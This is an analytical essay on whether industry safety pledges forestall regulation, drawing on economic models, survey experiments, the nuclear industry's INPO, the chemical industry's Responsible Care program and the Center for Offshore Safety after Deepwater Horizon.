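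A pledge that forestalls a law benefits every company in the industry, so each would rather leave the cost to its competitors. A trade association can help them agree on a common standard. The economists argued that antitrust authorities should generally allow companies to cooperate this way on pollution, even though the authorities would object if the same companies agreed on prices.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) added time and consumer boycotts to the analysis. In the published version, who gains from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is ready to act. Without one, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and costs the firms money. With an active regulator, self-regulation helps firms and hurts activists because it can prevent stricter public rules. A boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there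 is no regulator, but public regulation more likely when there is one.

### Toxic chemicals and the threat of a law

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on American factories. A 1986 law required manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, many of them otherwise unregulated. The government published the first figures in June 1989. Between 1987 and 1992, releases of 17 of these chemicals fell by 40%, although no regulation required the reduction.

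The economists expected larger cuts in pollution where the threat of a law was greater, and they measured that threat by how many people in each state belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council. Membership could also depend on pollution, since people who care about the environment may prefer to live in cleaner states. The economists therefore predicted membership from education, voting and other characteristics, and found that states with higher predicted membership released less pollution per dollar of output from the main polluting industries. Over the period, the dirtier states moved closer to the cleaner ones, except Montana, where the economists thought organizing was still too difficult to worry firms.

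These results are consistent with companies cleaning up because they fear a law, but other explanations are possible. Educated voters may put pressure on companies as customers or neighbors, whether or not a law is likely. Share prices of reporting companies fell on the day the government first published the data, and the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. They may have feared regulation or wanted to please investors.

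The study relates the threat of a law to voluntary cuts, but doesn't test whether those cuts then made a law less likely.

### How voters, activists and officials respond

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments asking voters, environmental activists and government officials whether they would still want a law if companies acted voluntarily. Demands from these groups often lead to regulation.

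One group of activists came from the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organization. In late 2013, 2,374 of its members, donors and email subscribers completed the survey. For another group, the researchers emailed 10,710 people who had signed an online petition about climate change, and 1,722 (16%) responded. They also surveyed the American public and two samples of officials.

The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues covered six issues, according to their supplement. Respondents read one short argument for a strict environmental law and one against it, then said whether the government should adopt it. The researchers then described a voluntary program that every company in the industry had joined, and another that only half had joined, and asked the question again. The program was either "shallow" or "deep", depending on how much the companies promised.

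| Proposed law | Shallow program | Deep program |
|---|---|---|
| Ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drinks | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Require 60 miles per gallon from all new cars by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban sales of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Ban wind turbines where birds may be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer |
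| Ban genetically modified foods | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |

Relatively modest programs made all three groups less likely to want the stricter law. In simulations reported by Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies joined a shallow program, and 4% when all joined a deep one. The shallow program produced about four-fifths of the reduction that the deep one did. Programs that only half the companies joined seem to have made little difference, whether deep or shallow.

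Participation therefore mattered more than what the companies promised. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they observed the effect "only when nearly all companies" took part. In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that the effect was strongest when all of them did. The experiments compared full participation with half, so they don't show how many companies can refuse to join before a program stops reducing demand for a law.

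Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look more responsible than they are, may work. That worry is reasonable, but some of the shallow programs were substantial. Only 2–3% of the world's oceans were protected from tuna fishing at the time, so promising to avoid 20% of the tuna's waters was a large change. The car program was closer to greenwashing, because existing rules already required an average of about 38 or 39 miles per gallon by 2020. Respondents who did not know these figures would have had trouble telling a deep program from a shallow one, so the small difference between the programs' effects may reflect a lack of information rather than indifference to what was promised.

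### When corporate action increases support

Voluntary action can also increase demand for law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered whether a company's voluntary change leads people to see less need for a law, because companies seem to be managing the problem already, or convinces them that the problem is serious enough to regulate. In two studies, they found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

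Dana and Nadler asked whether people would support a law requiring the practice that a company had adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked instead about laws that went much further than the voluntary program, such as a ban on plastic containers when companies had promised to recycle more. Someone could consistently think both that a recycling program makes a ban unnecessary and that the government should require every company to join the program. If people reason this way, a pledge may weaken support for a strict law while strengthening support for a modest one that makes the pledge mandatory.

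The number of companies that act probably matters too. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes the wider project behind Dana and Nadler's work. One question in that project was whether McDonald's customers would be more willing to support a ban on cages for hens after the company stopped selling eggs from caged hens. A change by one large company shows that the new practice is affordable and makes its competitors the obvious target for a law, whereas a law seems less necessary once the whole industry has joined. This fits Malhotra's finding that a program that half the industry hasn't joined does little to reduce demand for regulation.

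A respected company can also influence people who distrust activists or the government. That might explain why political orientation mattered. The result could differ for an unpopular industry or one that has just had a fatal accident.

A firm that has already paid for a safer process may welcome a statute that imposes the same cost on its rivals. Dana and Nadler, citing earlier research, note that regulators can also respond to a voluntary improvement by expecting more from the company that made it. A pledge might then make stricter treatment more likely, at least for the firms that signed it.

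### From survey answers to legislation

The experiments are good evidence that information about voluntary programs can change what people say they want, but weaker evidence about which laws pass. Respondents had to suppose that all the companies had agreed to a program, and nobody told them that the companies might break the agreement or that critics considered it inadequate. In an actual campaign, many people would never hear of the program, and some would hear about it from its opponents. Asking the same question several times may also encourage people to change their answers, a problem Malhotra and colleagues tested for.

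The theory of forestalling is about the effort people put into organizing a campaign for a ban, which takes far more work than telling a researcher that a ban is unnecessary. The activists' answers are therefore more relevant to the theory than the voters', since a campaign can survive a fall in public support but not the loss of the people who run it. Officials' answers matter for a similar reason, although a bill also needs a place on the agenda and enough votes. For instance, a small shift in public opinion might not have been enough to bring the offshore liability bill to a vote in the Senate in 2010.

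None of the six issues began with a disaster. An accident can make people angry and suspicious of the industry that caused it, so the same pledge reassures fewer of them. A disaster could also make a pledge more effective, because it draws in many people who would be satisfied by any visible response and would then stop paying attention. Malhotra's simulated percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a pledge would change the chance of a law after a particular accident.

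### The case for voluntary action

A pledge can take effect sooner than a rule. Offshore operators, for example, could have followed the industry's voluntary safety management standard during the years the Interior Department took to make it compulsory. Activists often turn to companies because they think legislation takes too long and opponents can easily block it. But Egorov and Harstad found that the possibility of self-regulation causes delays as well as saving administrative costs, presumably because a regulator who hopes firms will act on their own has a reason to wait.

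Voluntary action may also be the only action available. Vandenbergh (2013), in *Private Environmental Governance*, pointed out that Congress passed no major environmental statute between 1991 and 2012, and that private standards and monitoring filled part of the gap. Dana and Nadler cite his estimate that private certification systems governed 14% of the world's temperate rainforests and 7% of its fisheries. These figures measure coverage, not effectiveness. Private programs may also have been one reason Congress felt less pressure to act.

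Even a weak pledge is an improvement, however, if the law had little chance of passing. Suppose the invented law had only a 5% chance and the pledge reduced that to zero. Expected safety would rise from 0.5 units to 2, but the industry's expected cost would also rise, from 5 to 10, so it would need some other reason to make the pledge. Such reasons seem to be common. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) notes that companies and governments often reach voluntary agreements when there is no strong threat of regulation. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions as one possible motive that reducing pollution may save money, since pollution may be a sign of wasteful production.

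Maxwell and colleagues argued that, under certain conditions, both firms and citizens are better off when a pledge forestalls a law than when citizens fight for the law with no pledge in place. Firms would not make the pledge unless they gained from it. Citizens who fight after a pledge do better than they would without one, because they end up with less pollution and spend less on lobbying. If they choose not to fight after a pledge, they must consider that at least as good as fighting after it, and therefore better than fighting with no pledge.

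The argument is valid within the model, but it counts the money citizens save by not campaigning as a benefit to them, so they could be better off overall while getting less safety. People who would never have joined a campaign get the lower level of safety without that saving. The result also depends on how the two sides' lobbying efforts affect each other. Finally, the model compares the pledge only with the law that lobbying would have produced. Because citizens are numerous and many leave the campaigning to others, that law would usually be too weak, and a pledge can be even weaker.

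Citizens in the model also know exactly what the firms have done. Malhotra's experiments cast doubt on this, since people responded mainly to the number of companies taking part. He therefore thought it might be important for outside bodies to audit voluntary programs and publicize their findings.

Maxwell and colleagues assumed that firms could not go back on a pledge. Some firms can bind themselves this way, for instance by building cleaner technology into a factory or by selling an environmental group the legal right to forbid clear-cutting in a forest. A promise to train workers better or inspect equipment more often is much easier to abandon.

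## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear operators and chemical makers each promised to manage safety better after a disaster in their industry, a promise that is easy to abandon. The nuclear operators let experts from outside the company inspect and grade their plants, while the chemical companies graded themselves for about 15 years before their trade association required outside checks.

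### After Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. In its October report, the commission told the industry that following regulations was not enough to make a plant safe. It wanted companies to "set and police" their own standards of excellence, submit to independent evaluations and share what they learned from operating every plant. It also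 asked state regulators to consider safety when they set electricity prices, because a utility that couldn't recover the cost of an improvement might put it off.

The commission did not intend any of this to replace regulation. It proposed a new federal agency with strict standards in place of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Carter kept the NRC but gave its chairman more power.

The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the Kemeny Commission published its report, which calls the institute "recently created". Claims Journal (2010) instead describes INPO as a product of the commission's recommendations. In the presentation *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, says industry leaders formed it in less than six months. He lists its four main programs as evaluating plants, training,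 analyzing events and assisting companies.

The institute is a nonprofit that the companies fund. According to its own description in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member since the beginning. It had 27 members in 2007.

### How the institute evaluates a plant

About every two years, a team of institute staff and experienced people from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch the control room crew, follow maintenance workers and compare what they see with the institute's standards. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 experts had taken part. The visitors from other companies also take ideas back to their own plants.

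The team leader then presents the findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. The institute rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it reveals them to the other chief executives at an annual conference, where an executive with a badly run plant has to face the people whose business that plant threatens.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of the institute, attributes much of the companies' compliance to this peer pressure. The title refers to the belief among utilities after Three Mile Island that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. The Price-Anderson Act adds a financial reason for the pressure, because the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance. Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and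 argues that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly own, has required companies to share their evaluation reports with it and has considered the ratings when setting premiums. The institute can also go to the NRC, which can shut a reactor. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

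### Peach Bottom

Rees's best-known case is Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, the institute's president, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), a Philadelphia Electric executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC, which later released it.

In December 1984 the institute's evaluators found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the company's top two executives that supervision and accountability were weak. A year later the institute gave the plant a 5. The institute's leaders found management so defensive at the exit meeting that they sent the chief executive a special letter. The rating improved to a 4 in late 1986. The NRC was also criticizing the company, and the NRC chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

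On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. The engineers first told the company's managers about the operators, and when that achieved nothing, they reported the operators to the NRC. People interviewed in the company's internal investigation described operators playing video games and having rubber band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

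The company blamed the operators and reorganized. When the institute's team reported more problems that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realized the company had just reorganized. Pate wrote that "a reorganization solves few problems", particularly when the same people move to new jobs. The plant's rating was back at 5. Pate told the board that senior management was at fault, and he asked the company to send his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. The company's top two executives left in 1988, and the plant didn't restart until 1989.

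The case supports Rees's claim that the institute could judge a company's management and help force a change. But for more than two years after the 1984 evaluation, criticism from peers and private warnings from the NRC failed. The insurance link apparently failed too, although the insurer had been entitled to the reports since November 1984. The company replaced its leaders only after the NRC's order stopped it from selling the plant's electricity.

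### Did the institute make plants safer?

American reactors ran better after 1980. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. A typical reactor had around seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980, but by the 2000s most had none in a given year. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. In the same years, the NRC imposed many new requirements and crews gained experience. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets and earned nothing from an idle plant. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that deregulation and the accompanying mergers improved operating performance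 by about 10%. Output also barely rose in the institute's first five years, which counts against it as the cause, though changing how companies manage plants could easily take that long.

High output is also an imperfect sign of safety. A plant can produce more electricity in a given year by postponing an inspection, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In March 2002, workers there found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurized water.

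The corrosion had gone on for years. Teams from the institute had visited regularly and the NRC had its own inspectors at the plant, but neither had made the company find the hole. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the company run it until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. A regulator's power to shut a plant gives an industry's own inspectors little support if the regulator is reluctant to use it.

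Critics also object that the institute keeps its findings secret. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project sued the NRC for copies of institute reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court held that the agency could withhold information that the institute supplied voluntarily and didn't normally publish.

The institute argues in its defense that people speak more freely to colleagues when their answers won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is probably true, but outsiders then can't tell whether the evaluators are strict or whether a company has acted on their advice. Peach Bottom ran for about 15 months after receiving the institute's worst rating, and people living nearby had no way of knowing.

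### Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association launched Responsible Care the following year. The association's president, Jean Bélanger, explained in 1991 that if a paint company made a mistake, the headlines would blame chemicals and "we will all be tarred by the same brush" (Webb, *Voluntary Codes*).

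The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, adopted the Responsible Care program in October 1989, according to King and Lenox. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as pollution, accident prevention and talking to neighbors. They specified practices but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

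Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by 2000. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This leniency was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

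### Members' pollution

Most chemical companies never joined, so researchers could compare members with nonmembers. King and Lenox used the federal inventory of toxic releases to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating companies grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the size of spill that companies have to report to the government. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then compared each plant with others in its branch of the industry:

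relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted for a plant of that size and branch

Companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than others in their sectors, and they polluted more. Pollution fell by nearly 50% across the industry over the decade, but members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers did. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They found no evidence that the program had improved members' environmental performance, and were cautious about claiming that it had worsened it.

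Self-selection makes it hard to measure the effect of Responsible Care. If companies with hard-to-fix plants were more likely to join, members would improve slowly whether or not the program worked. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and if Dow joins as a result, its Louisiana plant enters the program for reasons unrelated to conditions there.

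In an early draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership either made no difference on average or, in several versions of the analysis, raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9%. In the final version, published in 2013, they studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

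This result depends heavily on the correction. In the draft's uncorrected figures, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by only 2.6% at others. The method also assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread between a company's plants, which seems doubtful. But if Dow did take its New Jersey improvements to Louisiana, the analysis would count the cleaner air there as an effect of Responsible Care, so this error would tend to make the program look more effective than it was. It is fairly safe to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce members' pollution, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

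### Accidents and certification

The program may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. In their main estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction.

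*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that members had more accidents than nonmembers, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The program looks effective only because of the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without it. That is almost four times the rate at other plants, which seems high even for companies with more dangerous processes. The main result was also significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents wasn't significant. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the program gave a smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This estimate is more believable, though matching can't account for unmeasured differences.

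Their explanation for why accidents might fall while pollution didn't is convincing. Preventing an accident saves a company money on damage, liability and insurance, and often requires little more than attention from managers. Chief executives of leading companies pressed laggards at quarterly regional meetings, which could have led managers to pay more attention. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less.

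The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded to the early criticism by changing the program. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) cited a representative who said the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added outside verification of security. From 2005, all members had to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

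Two studies tested the certification requirement by comparing changes at members' plants with changes at other plants:

effect of certification = change at members' plants − change at other plants

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants over the same period and found no discernible effect on emissions. Serious accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest improvement, but pollution is measured every year, so a large effect on emissions should have been visible.

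The American Chemistry Council says its members' employee safety record was almost three times better than the chemical industry's overall as of 2024. Members tend to be large companies that might have better records anyway, so this doesn't show that Responsible Care is the reason.

### Why the programs may have had different results

The two programs differed in several ways at once.

| Feature | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care |
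|---|---|---|
| Exposure to another company's accident | Reputation and shared legal liability | Mainly reputation |
| Participation | Every operator; 27 members in 2007 | About 160 of some 1,500 companies in 1996 |
| Inspection | Experts from the institute and other companies | Self-assessment; mandatory certification from 2005 |
| Penalties | Embarrassment, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, unused by 2000 |
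| Regulator | One specialized agency that can shut a reactor | Separate agencies for pollution and worker safety |

Shared exposure helps explain why both industries founded a program, but not why companies followed the rules. Chemical makers knew that the public judged them together, yet each could benefit from the program's good name while leaving the expense to others. The program did seem to protect that name. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. A program can therefore improve an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner, and a better reputation may weaken demand for a law.

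Nuclear operators could watch one another more easily because there were few of them. They also had less reason to object to the cost of safety, because in the 1980s most were regional monopolies that could pass approved expenses on to customers. Chemical makers competed with one another and with more than a thousand companies outside the program.

Inspection alone seems to have achieved little. Certification added outside inspectors to Responsible Care but no strong penalties, and neither accidents nor pollution changed measurably. The nuclear institute's inspectors knew far more about the plants they visited, but Philadelphia Electric still ignored them until the NRC intervened.

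A credible penalty from outside the industry is therefore the most likely explanation for the nuclear institute's greater influence, although comparing two programs can't prove it. King and Lenox similarly suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both judge a company's performance and punish it. William Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, said in 2010 that any offshore version of the nuclear institute would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

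## The Center for Offshore Safety

The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended in January 2011 that oil companies create an offshore safety body like the nuclear industry's. It wanted the body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is the oil industry's main lobbying group and also writes its standards. Two months later, API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units.

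### Why the commission distrusted API

*Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster* (Weaver, 2014) reports that by 2010, federal offshore regulations had made about 80 of the industry's 240 recommended standards binding. API's technical staff developed these standards while its lobbyists fought regulation, and the commission thought the lobbying compromised the standards work. Weaver notes that API's standards increasingly reflected what almost every operator could already achieve. Because the regulator relied on these standards, their weaknesses carried over into federal rules.

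API had also spent two decades resisting a rule on safety management. Nieves-Zárate recounts this history in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, a chapter in a 2023 book edited by Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz. In 1991 MMS, then the offshore regulator, began work on a rule requiring every operator to have a safety management program. API asked it to wait while the industry wrote its own standard. MMS agreed, and in 1993 API published Recommended Practice 75 as voluntary guidance. When MMS proposed a mandatory version in 2009, API argued that the industry's safety record was admirable and that voluntary programs worked best.

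This is more direct evidence of forestalling than survey experiments can provide, because the regulator put off a specific rule in return for a voluntary standard. But API may not deserve all the blame for the delay. Weaver also describes falling budgets at MMS and political appointees who were skeptical of new rules.

### Governance and membership

API approves the center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews what the center produces for companies or the public. The board has up to 24 members from oil producers, drilling contractors, service companies and industry associations. Nieves-Zárate suggests adding representatives of offshore workers. In 2020 API announced the center's new director together with its own new vice president for upstream policy, a former corporate lobbyist, as Offshore Engineer's *API Names Upstream Policy VP* reported.

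The National Academies partly defended this arrangement in 2023. The center belongs to API's technical side, which is organized separately from its advocacy, and sharing API's offices and administration leaves more money for safety work. This defense addresses the complaint about efficiency better than the one about independence, since API still approves the board.

Membership was initially open only to companies working in deep water. In 2015 the center opened it to all offshore companies and made it compulsory for API members that operate offshore, but it is voluntary for other companies. By March 2021 the center had 18 members, two fewer than in 2016. They included 11 of about 60 operators in US waters and three of about 17 drilling contractors.

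Cost was the largest barrier to joining, according to the center's own article in Hart Energy. In 2021 the center stopped charging API members separate dues, and it cut the fee for everyone else to $5,000. Smaller companies then began to join. Because most members are large, they account for a disproportionate share of the industry, with about 60% of production according to the National Academies and 75% of working hours according to World Oil (2022).

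### Two federal rules on safety management

A Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS) is a company's organized way of finding and controlling hazards before they cause an accident. The first federal rule, issued in October 2010, made all 13 elements of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory. These elements include analyzing the hazards at each facility, maintaining equipment, training contractors and investigating incidents. Another element, management of change, requires a company to consider what new dangers arise when it alters equipment, replaces a contractor or hands work from one shift to the next.

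Many large operators already had a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). The *SEMS Fact Sheet* from BSEE, which became the safety regulator in 2011, explains that these systems had limited effect because they were voluntary. Operators had until November 2011 to put a system in place and until November 2013 to submit a first audit. They could use their own employees as auditors.

Companies used such different methods and report formats in the first audits that BSEE could not tell whether many of the systems worked. The agency cited 12 operators for missing the deadline and ordered five of them to stop work because they had submitted neither audit plans nor audits.

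A second rule, in 2013, added four elements that give workers a larger role. One is stop-work authority, which lets anyone halt a job that looks dangerous. The rule also required outside auditors, against the advice of a 2012 National Academies committee. The committee argued in *Conclusions and Recommended Approach* that a company's own experts, if drawn from outside the operation being audited, knew better than outside auditors where to look, and that managers would take their findings more seriously. A representative of the center told the committee that if BSEE required outside audits, his company would add them to its internal ones.

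The committee's argument applies to a company like Shell or ExxonMobil, which can send auditors from another part of the business. The committee acknowledged that small operators often lack such people. The public also has little reason to trust a company's audit of itself. BSEE could have required both kinds of audit from companies large enough to do them.

### From operator to regulator

An audit now involves the operator, an audit firm, the center and the regulator:

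1. The center accredits audit firms, checking their auditors' qualifications against its own standards. It had accredited five firms by 2021.
2. The operator engages one of these firms and sends the regulator an audit plan. The regulator can change the list of facilities the auditors will visit.
3. The auditors examine all 17 elements of the operator's system and report any deficiencies.
4. The operator sends the regulator the report and a plan for correcting the deficiencies. The regulator can reject the plan or its timetable.
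5. If the regulator still has concerns, it can order another audit or carry one out itself. It can also fine the operator or shut down its equipment.

The center wrote guidance on audits and began an accreditation program in 2012, when no regulation required either. The 2013 rule made three of its documents binding, and in 2015 BSEE approved it as the only body that could accredit auditors. Since June 2015, operators have had to follow the center's auditing standards and hire a firm it has accredited, even if they have never joined the center. The commission had wanted to reduce the regulator's dependence on API, but the reforms gave API a role in supervision as well as in writing standards.

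BSEE can audit the center, but Nieves-Zárate found that the regulations contain no penalties for the center if it accredits poor auditors. The regulations require the center to avoid conflicts of interest with the audit firms, but do not require the firms to avoid them with the operators they audit. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, warned in 2016 that the arrangement could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation" unless BSEE checked the quality of audits itself.

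### What the audits have achieved

Accreditation improved the audits. After the second round, which covered 60 audits, BSEE credited the center with making reports consistent enough to compare. Of the auditors' findings in that round, 47% were deficiencies, 28% were opportunities for improvement and 25% were good practices. An analysis of the third round, which covered 52 systems, found that reports had improved again and that the systems were maturing.

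But in both rounds, most deficiencies concerned the same few elements, including safe work practices, hazard analysis and equipment maintenance. Half the deficiencies in the third round arose because companies were not properly following procedures they had written. Auditors also still worked through a checklist of all 17 elements, although BSEE had suggested after the second round that they concentrate on the riskiest operations.

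BSEE seems to have punished missing paperwork more readily than poor safety management. Its 2019 enforcement policy mostly limits citations to cases in which an operator fails to submit a required document. Nieves-Zárate could not establish how often BSEE had ordered extra audits or penalized a badly run system, because the agency's published list of violations doesn't give the reasons. BSEE did not publish its analyses of the second and third rounds of audits until 2020. By then the center had used anonymous data from BSEE to publish its own analysis of 47 third-round audits, so the industry body was more open than the regulator on this point.

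### Voluntary data and missing companies

The center has collected incident reports from its members since 2013. Its most serious category includes deaths, losses of well control, spills of at least 10,000 gallons and accidents causing at least $1 million in damage. Members reported 14 such incidents in 2020 and 10 in 2021. The center also asks members how much of their critical maintenance and testing they finished on schedule. Operators averaged 89.2% in 2021, but one managed only 72.4%, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023).

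The center's performance reports don't name the companies responsible for incidents. Companies may therefore share information they would otherwise keep from competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers, but customers, workers and investors can't put pressure on the worst performer.

The blog Bud's Offshore Energy compared the center's figures with BSEE's and found that the center had recorded only three of 12 occupational deaths from 2020 to 2024. Several of the missing deaths, including four in a 2022 helicopter crash on a platform, happened at companies outside the center, which collects data only from members. The center also left out a 2024 death during work for a member, a more troubling omission because its program should have captured that death.

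Members accounted for 78% of offshore working hours in 2024, but some of the companies that most need attention were not members. These include Cox, which had by far the most violations that year, and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig. The blog recommends making complete reporting compulsory for every operator, through contracts or, if necessary, a federal requirement, and having an independent body audit what companies submit.

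A National Academies report on offshore safety culture had called for something similar in May 2016. Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) summarizes its main proposal, that every company working in the Gulf should have to join an independent safety organization with no advocacy role. The report suggested that the center could become that organization.

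Charlie Williams, then the center's director, replied that he would "love for everybody to be a member" but that non-members already benefited, because the center's audit documents were free online and essentially every SEMS audit had used its methods. The documents were indeed free, but a company could use them without showing its accident record to other executives. Having to show that record was a large part of how the nuclear institute influenced its members.

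The center does little of this even with its members. The National Academies found in 2023 that the center was not a forum where top executives led or put pressure on one another, and attributed the industry's reluctance to share information partly to fear of lawsuits. In Nieves-Zárate's account of the audit system, BSEE imposes all the penalties for poor safety management. A company can also leave the center and keep drilling, because membership is not a condition of operating offshore.

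### The accident record

The figures before 2010 are poor because companies reported their working hours voluntarily. The commission found that from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones. Bud's Offshore Energy counts at least 38 deaths in the Gulf in the ten years before the blowout, 17 of them from falls. BSEE (2025) recorded 22 deaths in all US offshore oil and gas operations from 2011 to 2020. It is not known how much of that decline reflects less work.

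BSEE's annual counts from 2010 on can be adjusted for activity. The table gives rates per 100 million hours of work, roughly what 50,000 people work in a year, and excludes Covid-19 cases. Serious injuries are those that cause lost days, restricted duties or a transfer. BSEE used to call a loss of well control a blowout, though most are far smaller than Macondo. The rate for losses of well control uses only the hours spent on drilling and related well work.

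| Period | Deaths | Serious injuries | Losses of well control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12.7 | 227 | 5.9 |
| 2011–2017 | 1.5 | 171 | 7.4 |
| 2018–2024 | 4.5 | 141 | 11.4 |

Only the injury rate improved throughout. The death rate tripled between the two later periods, but many of those deaths involved helicopters, diving or lifeboats, which other agencies investigate. Deaths within BSEE's jurisdiction numbered 10 in the first of these periods and 10 or 12 in the second, because BSEE's documents give different figures for 2024. The rate of these deaths still rose because people worked far fewer hours, but with numbers this small the increase could easily be due to chance.

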